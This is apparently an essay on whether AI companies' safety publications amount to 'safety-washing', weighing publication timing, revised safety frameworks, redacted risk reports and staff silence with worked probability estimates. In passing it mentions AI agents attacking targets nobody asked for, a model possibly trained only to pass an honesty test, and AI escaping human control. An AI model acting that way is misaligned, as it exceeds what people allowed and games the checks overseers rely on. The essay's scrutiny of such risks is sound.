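Anthropic argues that the facts changed. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By September 2026, he wrote, AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would include limits on how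 fast AI could improve itself, and said the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check the claim about evaluators more easily than the one about revenue.

A call to slow down also seems unlikely to help sell shares in a company whose value depends on fast growth. Altman evidently thought public alarm about safety was a reason to delay a sale. Anthropic's sale succeeded, but investors may have bought the shares despite the essay.

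### Half the year looks suspicious

Suppose twelve events a year matter to an AI company, spread evenly, and a critic is suspicious of anything the company publishes within seven days of one. Each event then covers 15 days, the day itself and seven on either side. Together the events cover 180 of the year's 365 days, or 49 percent, so the critic would be suspicious of about half the company's publications even if it chose their dates at random.

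If a company that times its publications publishes inside a window 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.49, or about 1.8. That ratio is evidence only that the company planned the date.

A critic could find more than twelve events. Around the accord alone, they could have chosen Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before, OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the rollout of a new model, or the coming midterm elections. With 24 evenly spread events, the windows would cover 360 days, and almost anything a company published would look suspiciously timed.

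Real events cluster, which lowers the total somewhat. The accord and the report of the FTC inquiry were a day apart, so their two windows together cover 16 days instead of 30. But publications also cluster, often around the same events.

To connect Amodei's essay with the accord, a critic must allow a gap of 17 days between a publication and an event. If twelve events are spaced evenly through a year, every day falls within 17 days of one. Even if the critic counts only the 17 days before each event, that includes 204 days, or 56 percent of the year.

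The share sale is harder to treat this way because the preparations lasted months. Karpf links to a report of 25 August on what Anthropic was expected to tell investors, and trading began on 19 November, so the sale was in the news for at least 87 days. Amodei writes about AI policy and the dangers of AI so often that an essay in that period is not surprising. He published one long warning on 26 January, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Including the September and November essays, he wrote at least four that year. If four essays fell on random days of the year, the chance that at least one would land in those 87 days is 1 − (278/365)⁴, or about 66 percent.

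### Narrower windows and predictions

A critic can strengthen the inference by counting only publications within two days of each event. The twelve five-day windows then cover 60 days, or 16.4 percent of the year. Some publications that a company did time will now fall outside the windows, but if 70 percent still fall inside, the likelihood ratio for planning rises to about 4.3.

Before looking at the dates, the critic has to decide how close to an event a publication must be to count as suspicious. Someone who starts from a framework published two days before a vote and then picks a two-day window will always find a match. The critic also has to count the publications that fall outside the window, which get little coverage.

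A critic who predicts a publication in advance has to choose both the event and the time window before seeing what the company publishes. Suppose a company issues six major safety publications a year, and in August a critic predicts that one will appear in the seven days before a particular vote in October. If the company ignores the vote, the chance of this is 1 − (358/365)⁶, or about 11 percent. If a company that times its publications would fulfil the prediction 80 percent of the time, it is about 7 times as likely to do so as a company that ignores the vote. For a company with 24 publications a year, the chance of a coincidence is 37 percent and the ratio falls to about 2.

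Predictions about when a company will publish work best for summits and votes, because their dates are public. They are harder to make for share sales, because a company knows when it will file before its critics do. Still, a critic who had predicted a major essay from Amodei in the week before Anthropic's filing could not have counted his September essay as a match, because it came more than a month too early.

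### Deadlines and incidents

Summit organizers often ask companies for documents, so publishing one near a summit may not be a sign of safety-washing. The companies that made the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Anthropic welcomed commitments from more than 16 companies before it. xAI published its framework that month, which may look like an attempt to impress the delegates, but it would have missed the deadline if it had waited until March.

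Laws also affect when some safety publications appear. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's policy proposals, notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards. The date of a system card mostly reflects the product schedule. Anthropic's registration statement is a clearer example. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported the statement's warning that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. The warning appeared shortly before a share sale because US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks before selling them shares.

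Incidents can also prompt a document and an inquiry at about the same time, without either causing the other. Ruberry describes the FTC's inquiry as the first major US regulatory action after reports of rogue AI incidents and warnings of existential risk. The White House meeting that produced the accord was meant to address public fears about the same technology. The two could easily have come within weeks of each other without anyone planning it. A critic who argues that the companies signed the accord to soften the inquiry would have to show that the companies knew the inquiry was coming and had some say over the date of the White House meeting. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from that day announces an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which suggests that the administration had its own purposes.

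The publication may even have helped cause the event. Amodei's essay was one of the warnings that preceded the inquiry, and he later noted that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. If the essay influenced the accord, their closeness suggests that officials listened to him.

### Timing with other evidence

Timing is weaker evidence of safety-washing than of planning, because honest companies also plan when to publish. Suppose 90 percent of companies that safety-wash time their publications, and so do 60 percent of the others. With the two-day window and the figures above, the probability that a publication falls inside a window is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.164, or 65 percent, for the first group and 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.164, or 49 percent, for the second. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so a reader who began with a one in five suspicion should raise it to about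 one in four. These figures are invented, but to get a much higher ratio, a critic would have to argue that honest companies rarely time their publications.

Vague language doesn't always strengthen the case that a well-timed publication is safety-washing. Critics of the White House accord called its language vague, and a document that is both vague and well timed looks worse than one that is only well timed. But an honest company hurrying to meet a summit's deadline will also tend to publish something vague, so the deadline can explain both the timing and the vagueness.

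An internal message would be much better evidence than timing, for example one in which a manager asks for a reassuring document before a vote and tells staff to leave out a bad test result. Such a message would show both the planning and the false impression, so the publication date would add almost nothing.

Outsiders can more easily watch what a company does after the event. Before its share sale, which is now complete, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access. If the company cut back that access in the following months without a good reason, the promise would look much more like it was written for investors. If the evaluators stayed and published findings that hurt the share price, that suspicion would be hard to maintain.

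## Does a gap between publication and conduct show safety-washing?

Suppose a company announces in January that it will test every new model for three months before releasing it. Critics could later accuse the company of falling short in four ways:

- Breach. In June it releases a model after one month of tests.
- Revision. In May, with a model nearly ready, it shortens the promised period to one month.
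- Narrow reading. It releases a model after one month and says this was only an update to an old model, so the promise didn't apply.
- Omission. It tests the model for three months but leaves the worst result out of its report.

A company that breaks a promise may have meant it when it was published and later given in to pressure. If the company revises the promise, the charge of safety-washing depends largely on whether readers knew it could be changed. If the company defends its conduct with a narrow reading of the promise, the wording may have been misleading from the start, because most readers took it to cover more. A report that omits a result misleads readers from the day it appears, so a critic who finds the missing result doesn't have to wait for the company's later conduct.

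### Two possible breaches

In August 2025 xAI published an unusually clear limit, saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

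xAI can hardly have built the model in a week, so it was presumably close to releasing it when it published the limit. Either it hadn't checked the model against the limit, or it already meant to exempt coding models and didn't write that down. The framework was therefore misleading on the day it appeared, which is not true of most promises that a company later breaks. xAI's next model in Gallagher's account, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent, just under the limit. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may only have trained it to pass the test.

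Anthropic had a longer lapse. In May 2025 it began using classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, alongside its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026.

It isn't clear that this broke the RSP. Since October 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and for "sufficiently trusted users", and the company could argue that contractors were among them. The lapse is also weak evidence that Anthropic didn't mean what it published in May 2025, because a company can sincerely intend to filter everything and overlook one channel. The public learned of the lapse from Anthropic's own risk report.

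### What Anthropic said about pausing

The most disputed gap is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its RSP. Until then, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. ASL-3 covers misuse and theft by non-state attackers. ASL-4 would have had to stop theft by state-backed attackers as well. Anthropic said it would pause if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards the company didn't have.

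Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removes that wording. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, restores a little of it.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
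|---|---|---|---|
| General promise | Anthropic won't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | As in 3.0 |
| When Anthropic will stop | It will pause training if a model reaches the level that needs ASL-3 security before that security is ready | It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
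| If a careless rival is close behind | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Neither promise to delay applies | As in 3.0 |

Version 3.0 defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic therefore promises to delay only models well beyond those it had in February, and only when its rivals are either far behind or all careful. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival has a comparable model.

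Anthropic added the line about strongly considering a pause in April and called the change mostly a clarification. Nobody could show that the company had broken it, because Anthropic could strongly consider a pause and then continue without one.

The older versions of Anthropic's policy also had an exception, and GovAI traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Version 2.2 puts this exception in its seventeenth footnote and the public commitment in the first sentence of its summary.

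Anthropic explains the revision as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

### The people who believed it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, thanked Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly ignoring its policy later. He did not think the company should pause merely because it had once said it would. But he argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that other developers and governments would now find it harder to trust any company's commitments.

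He cited what employees had told outsiders. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read it. Oliver Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

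Mowshowitz was also reminded of an earlier disappointment, when Anthropic pushed forward the frontier of AI capabilities after many people, himself included, had understood that it would not. They were then told that it had never promised to hold back. That case is weaker than the RSP one because the assurances were mostly private and, as he admits, may have changed in the retelling. The RSP was public, and anyone can compare what employees wrote about it with what happened.

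He argued that the exit clause in the old footnote is only a partial defence against the complaint that Anthropic changed its promise. The clause let Anthropic cross a dangerous line after a careless rival had done so, on the ground that one more developer would add little risk. The new policy lets Anthropic cross that line even if no rival has.

Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself.

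### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it, and the company publishes it before it takes effect. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

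In his account, the main purposes of such policies were to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that legislators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, not to bring about a unilateral pause. A policy could serve these purposes without being an unbreakable promise, as long as the company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set for itself.

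Karnofsky thought the old RSP had partly succeeded by that measure. To make its models resist jailbreaks, Anthropic needed researchers, engineers, customer staff and outside partners to cooperate on work that many of them would otherwise have put off. He believed the company would not have protected its models as well as it did without something like the RSP. The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic concentrated on a handful of measures against the theft of model weights, and he worried that it had neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

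The higher levels were the main problem. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and it was generally understood that the company would then have to keep out state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or something just as drastic. Staff who had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold knew that a "yes" could force such a step. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable calls.

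He also argued that pausing alone would persuade nobody, because a company that stopped work while the evidence was unclear might only look as if it was raising a false alarm. Anthropic, for example, activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping amateurs build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort and a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

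This is a good argument for changing the policy. A rule that gives the people applying it a reason to misjudge the evidence may make a company less safe, and Anthropic had already admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for AI research. The argument is a much weaker defence of Anthropic's earlier descriptions of the policy. The company could have called the RSP a set of ambitious standards from the beginning, and Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how people would treat later changes.

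### Insincere, mistaken or overtaken by events?

Anthropic mostly says that events have made its old promise outdated. Gallagher cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, another researcher there, said the company had misjudged what the prospects for policy and coordination would be by now.

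But a race among rivals was foreseeable. When METR proposed these policies in 2023, it discussed what a careful company should do if others rushed forward. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Karnofsky didn't claim to be surprised. He wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that the revision was mainly about design flaws.

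Insincerity doesn't fit the record well. A company that wanted only the credit for having a policy would have had little reason to build the ASL-3 protections, which annoyed some customers and took up a lot of staff time. Announcing the retreat in a document that journalists were certain to read wouldn't have helped such a company either. It's possible that some people at Anthropic took the pause literally while others saw it as a target, and that nobody made them settle the matter because each reading suited somebody.

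The 2023 document looks mainly like a foreseeable mistake. Anthropic promised to meet standards it had not yet defined, without knowing whether anyone could meet them. That is a lesser fault than lying, but it benefited Anthropic by winning the trust of people who might otherwise have opposed the company, as one would expect if incentives had biased the people who wrote the document.

The May 2025 version is harder to excuse. In February 2026 Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the change for about a year. If so, the person at Anthropic whose main job was the RSP probably already wanted to drop its central promise when the company published version 2.2 and again described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models. He was one adviser, not the company, and the board might have turned him down. But someone deciding whether to join Anthropic that summer would have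 wanted to know that he was pushing for the change.

GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exit, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, because a company that has to justify using an exit is tempted to argue that its own models add little risk even when they add a lot. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they had never thought it likely to pause.

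They did find that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. They also thought it could have offered more in exchange, such as a minimum number of staff working on the goals in its public roadmap. Anthropic would have given up relatively little by promising this whatever its rivals did, so the omission is stronger evidence of safety-washing than its refusal to promise a pause.

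### OpenAI and the meaning of "high"

OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as high-risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

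*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

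Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on substitutes, and its previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI writes that it is "activating the associated safeguards" for high cybersecurity risk. Gallagher points out that on page 29 the company concedes that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard, which a reader who stopped at the introduction would have missed. But OpenAI rated the model's risk as high without definitive evidence that it was, and a company determined to avoid the safeguards could have given a lower rating.

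If Calvin is right about the wording, OpenAI broke its own rule. If OpenAI is right, its framework led careful readers to expect a safeguard that OpenAI didn't intend to apply, and the company corrected them only when it had a model to release. Bad drafting is a much smaller fault than a broken promise, but it can mislead people just as much. A company that publishes its narrow reading months before relying on it is probably just being precise, but one that publishes it on the day of a release may have looked for a reading that allowed the release.

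Anthropic reserved a similar freedom for itself. Under another footnote in version 2.2, where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company will follow the judgement of its chief executive or the officer in charge, so readers at least know who will decide. The company also aims to clarify the wording in the next update.

The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards resumed after the company's security incident in July, when experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for the models it uses internally.

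Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also done additional ones. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unproven. Even if it did run on Gemini 3 Pro, a score that more than doubles is hard to describe as anything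 but a material increase.

### Not yet by a factor of two

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

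If the estimate was right, Anthropic's public statement was true but misleading. The number two mattered because, under the RSP, a doubling of the pace of AI progress crosses the threshold for automated research if automation plausibly caused much of it. A reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below that threshold, while a reader of the private one would have thought it might have reached it.

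METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the same section of the February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, and had expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

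This is better evidence of a misleading publication than anything in the dispute over the RSP, because Anthropic wrote both versions and expressed its doubt in only one, so nobody has to guess what it knew. The evidence that it intended to mislead is weaker, since a company that wanted to hide the figure would not have given it to an outside evaluator that had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

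Anthropic redefined the threshold in February, adjusted it in April and revised it again on 8 July, a week before the cutoff for the August report's coverage of its models. The company says the idea has proven difficult to put into measurable terms, which is believable, since "the pace of AI progress" has no agreed unit. But each revision makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the company has crossed the threshold.

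Anthropic also limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. This reason is respectable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic because it applies best to the evidence that would show how fast the company is progressing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw all of it might still disagree.

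### Counting promises

A safety framework contains many promises, and a company that tries hard to keep them all will probably break one eventually. Suppose a framework has 20 promises, and an honest company keeps each with a probability of 95 percent. If the promises are independent, the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A company that is safety-washing might keep each with a probability of 70 percent, and it will almost certainly break at least one. At least one breach is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the safety-washing company as at the honest one. If a critic checks all 20 promises and finds exactly five breaches, that result is about 80 times as likely at the safety-washing company.

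The Midas Project looks for violations, so its list cannot show what share of their promises companies keep. Two other studies examined the same things at every company.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, and applied it to the public record of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

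A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had done what it promised. Some of the 11 companies may have had excellent security and not disclosed it, as security teams often prefer. The scores are better evidence that the public can't check these commitments than that companies broke them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute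 averaged the grades within each area and then across the areas.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The index credits only these four companies and xAI, out of nine, with publishing or updating fuller safety frameworks, so the institute reported weakened or dropped promises at four of the five companies with such frameworks.

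When almost every company retreats from its promises, the retreat is weak evidence about any one company's honesty, because competition would push sincere companies to revise a burdensome promise and insincere ones would gladly follow. It is better evidence about how reliable the promises were. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for firm wording in the frameworks they scored, but a firm promise to pause turned out to give little assurance when the company could rewrite it. GovAI had worried in March that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return.

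The grades also depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, said the method penalised companies that release their models' weights. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. These problems affect its finding about pauses less than its grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

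### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic said it would strengthen its safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was well below a dangerous threshold, and it strengthened them in May 2025. It had promised a sabotage report for later models and published one for Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and it published the August report within six months of the new policy taking effect.

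These reports changed at least one critic's mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, admitted that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the idea. Anthropic was revealing a lot of new information that it didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, provided that the company was not silently leaving out the worst information. METR's later review of the section on research speed makes that condition more important.

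Anthropic has also done more than its policy required. Version 3.0 of the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic said it had no such model in August, but it let METR review two sections of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

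Writing reports is far easier than pausing, and a company under commercial pressure would probably keep its easier promises. The ASL-3 protections are the best counterexample. They took effort across the whole company, and Karnofsky was unsure afterwards whether they had been worth it.

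## Can a company ever refute the charge?

Defenders of AI companies complain that when a company does what its critics ask, the critics always find a new reason to call it insincere. A determined critic could explain away even Anthropic's ASL-3 protections as an investment in the company's reputation. If the defenders are right, the public learns nothing from the charge of safety-washing, because critics would make it whatever the company did.

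### The defenders' objection

Someone who doubts an oil company's green advertising can check its carbon emissions, but there is no comparable measure of an AI company's safety, because researchers disagree about which dangers matter and what would reduce them. A reader made this point in reply to the January 2023 warning against safety-washing. The reader fully expected companies to safety-wash, since advertising a virtue is always easier than practising it, but feared that the word would become "a bludgeon against anyone who doesn't agree with your personal opinion" about the best approach.

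The reader gave the example of a hypothetical researcher who thinks AI could kill many people through faulty weapons or medical systems, but finds the arguments that it could cause human extinction flimsy. The researcher therefore works on the dangers of existing systems and calls this AI safety. The label is accurate, but a critic who worries mainly about extinction could call it safety-washing. The reader shared the researcher's opinions and knew of many others who did, some perhaps secretly.

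Measurement has not become much easier since then. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers the companies' claims about this danger "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. A defender could add that if nobody can disprove the claims, critics are not justified in calling them false.

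Defenders also object that critics can turn any response into evidence. If a company publishes a long, detailed framework, critics can say it has better publicity than its rivals, and if it publishes little, they can call it secretive. For example, in September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators such as METR work inside Anthropic, roughly what many critics of the industry had wanted. Four days later, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called the plan a "fig leaf" and said it looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

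In the 2025 argument over Anthropic's fellows programme, the researcher who rejected the comparison with tobacco scientists also pointed out that "this person is wrong" is a simpler theory than "this person is safety-washing". The second theory requires a warped motive as well as a mistake, so a critic should start by thinking it less likely and should need more evidence for it. The researcher didn't want to rule it out. Someone who thought a colleague was probably mistaken and biased, with a 10 percent chance of intentional safety-washing, would have met much less resistance.

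### Untrustworthy compared with whom?

A similar dispute arose in November 2025 over a long post that called Anthropic "untrustworthy". The post accused the company's leaders of quietly dropping commitments, misleading investors and employees, and lobbying to weaken regulation.

One commenter agreed that the evidence was worth collecting but thought the post was trying to lower trust in Anthropic rather than understand it. The commenter asked whether the company was untrustworthy compared with other AI developers, companies in general or people in general, and said that "untrustworthy" was an "underspecified bludgeon" unless the post specified which. The commenter thought a good critic would name a standard of behaviour, compare the company with it, and consider that leaders sometimes have to change their minds. The commenter disclosed that about two-thirds of their wealth was in OpenAI shares,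 so they had little financial reason to defend Anthropic in particular.

The post's author replied that a simple verdict is sometimes accurate even when the system it describes is complicated, and offered to correct any detail that was wrong or unfair. Another person thought motives were beside the point, arguing that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and that readers needed to know whether to rely on the company's next commitment.

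Anthropic could refute that narrower accusation by showing that it never made a statement or that it kept to it, but it could not refute the adjective. The author did propose a sensible way to get from the facts to the verdict, which was to ask employees how likely they would be to see all these things if the company was honest with them, and how likely if it wasn't. Dividing one probability by the other gives a likelihood ratio. But the post collected facts that counted against Anthropic, and a reader who multiplies the ratios for those alone will end up suspicious of almost any company.

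### The critics' replies

The 2023 warning's author accepted the worry that the charge could be used as a bludgeon, but doubted that people know the correct approach to the climate or humane farming either. Experts still disagree about nuclear power, for instance, yet an energy company can mislead the public about its reactors.

A critic often doesn't need a theory of safety to make the charge. If a company tests a model for one month and announces that it tested for three, it has misled both people who fear extinction and people who fear biased hiring software. The objection is much stronger against critics who attack a company's choice of research. A critic who calls a line of research safety-washing only because they think it is useless is doing what the 2023 reader feared.

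Critics who object both to detailed documents and to silence can also deny that they have set a trap, because the two objections concern different faults. A detailed document may give a false impression, and a company that publishes nothing may be hiding a danger. A company can avoid both faults by publishing an accurate document. Critics set a trap only if they treat the document and its absence as evidence of the same fault.

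Oliver Habryka answered the argument from simplicity with his tobacco comparison. He thought that suspecting bias, even among sincere people, took no elaborate theory when billions of dollars were at stake.

The argument from simplicity correctly holds that a mistake with a particular cause can never be more probable than a mistake with any cause. But a critic who has found a mistake wants to know which cause is more likely. Suppose that 100 safety papers contain serious errors, and that commercial incentives explain 30 of them. Knowing that all 100 contain errors doesn't help anyone decide whether a given paper is one of the 30. In a field with little money, incentives might explain only 5. Habryka's point about incentives is a reason to start with an estimate nearer to 30 than to 5. The researcher's argument has more force against an accusation of knowing deception, because deception, unlike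 bias, requires a plan.

### Would insiders speak up?

The same researcher made a prediction that others could check. If a company were intentionally safety-washing, at least some of its safety staff would sincerely care about safety, and some of those people would resign and publicly accuse it of this. As far as the researcher knew, nobody had resigned from Anthropic and made this accusation, even privately.

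Habryka replied that he had talked to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and who he thought would call the situation safety-washing. They kept quiet partly because the company had asked people to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had said it did not plan to enforce these, but he took them as a sign that it was willing to attack people who spoke out. The post that called the company untrustworthy also reported that Anthropic had used concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for the same practice. Habryka also thought that silence is weak evidence about any organisation. He said that many former employees and collaborators of FTX knew how reckless it was, but very few spoke publicly.

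Outsiders can't check what Habryka's contacts would say, but numbers can illustrate his general point. Suppose that, over a few years, there is a 60 percent chance that somebody speaks out at a company that is safety-washing, and a 5 percent chance that a disgruntled employee makes the same accusation at an honest one. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42, so a reader who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the company was safety-washing should lower that to about 30 percent. If legal threats and valuable shares reduce the chances of speaking out to 15 and 2 percent, the ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.98, or 0.87, and the reader should go down only to about 46 percent. Discouraging staff from talking therefore makes their silence weaker evidence of the company's honesty.

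### Coxon's resignation

MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and posted on 8 September about unsafe development practices and how badly people underestimate AI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports an audience of 100 million people for his posts.

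According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. This makes him a more credible witness than someone who leaves with valuable shares and a new employer to promote. He also told Mills that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners", which is an accusation about conduct and could contradict what a company publishes about how careful it is.

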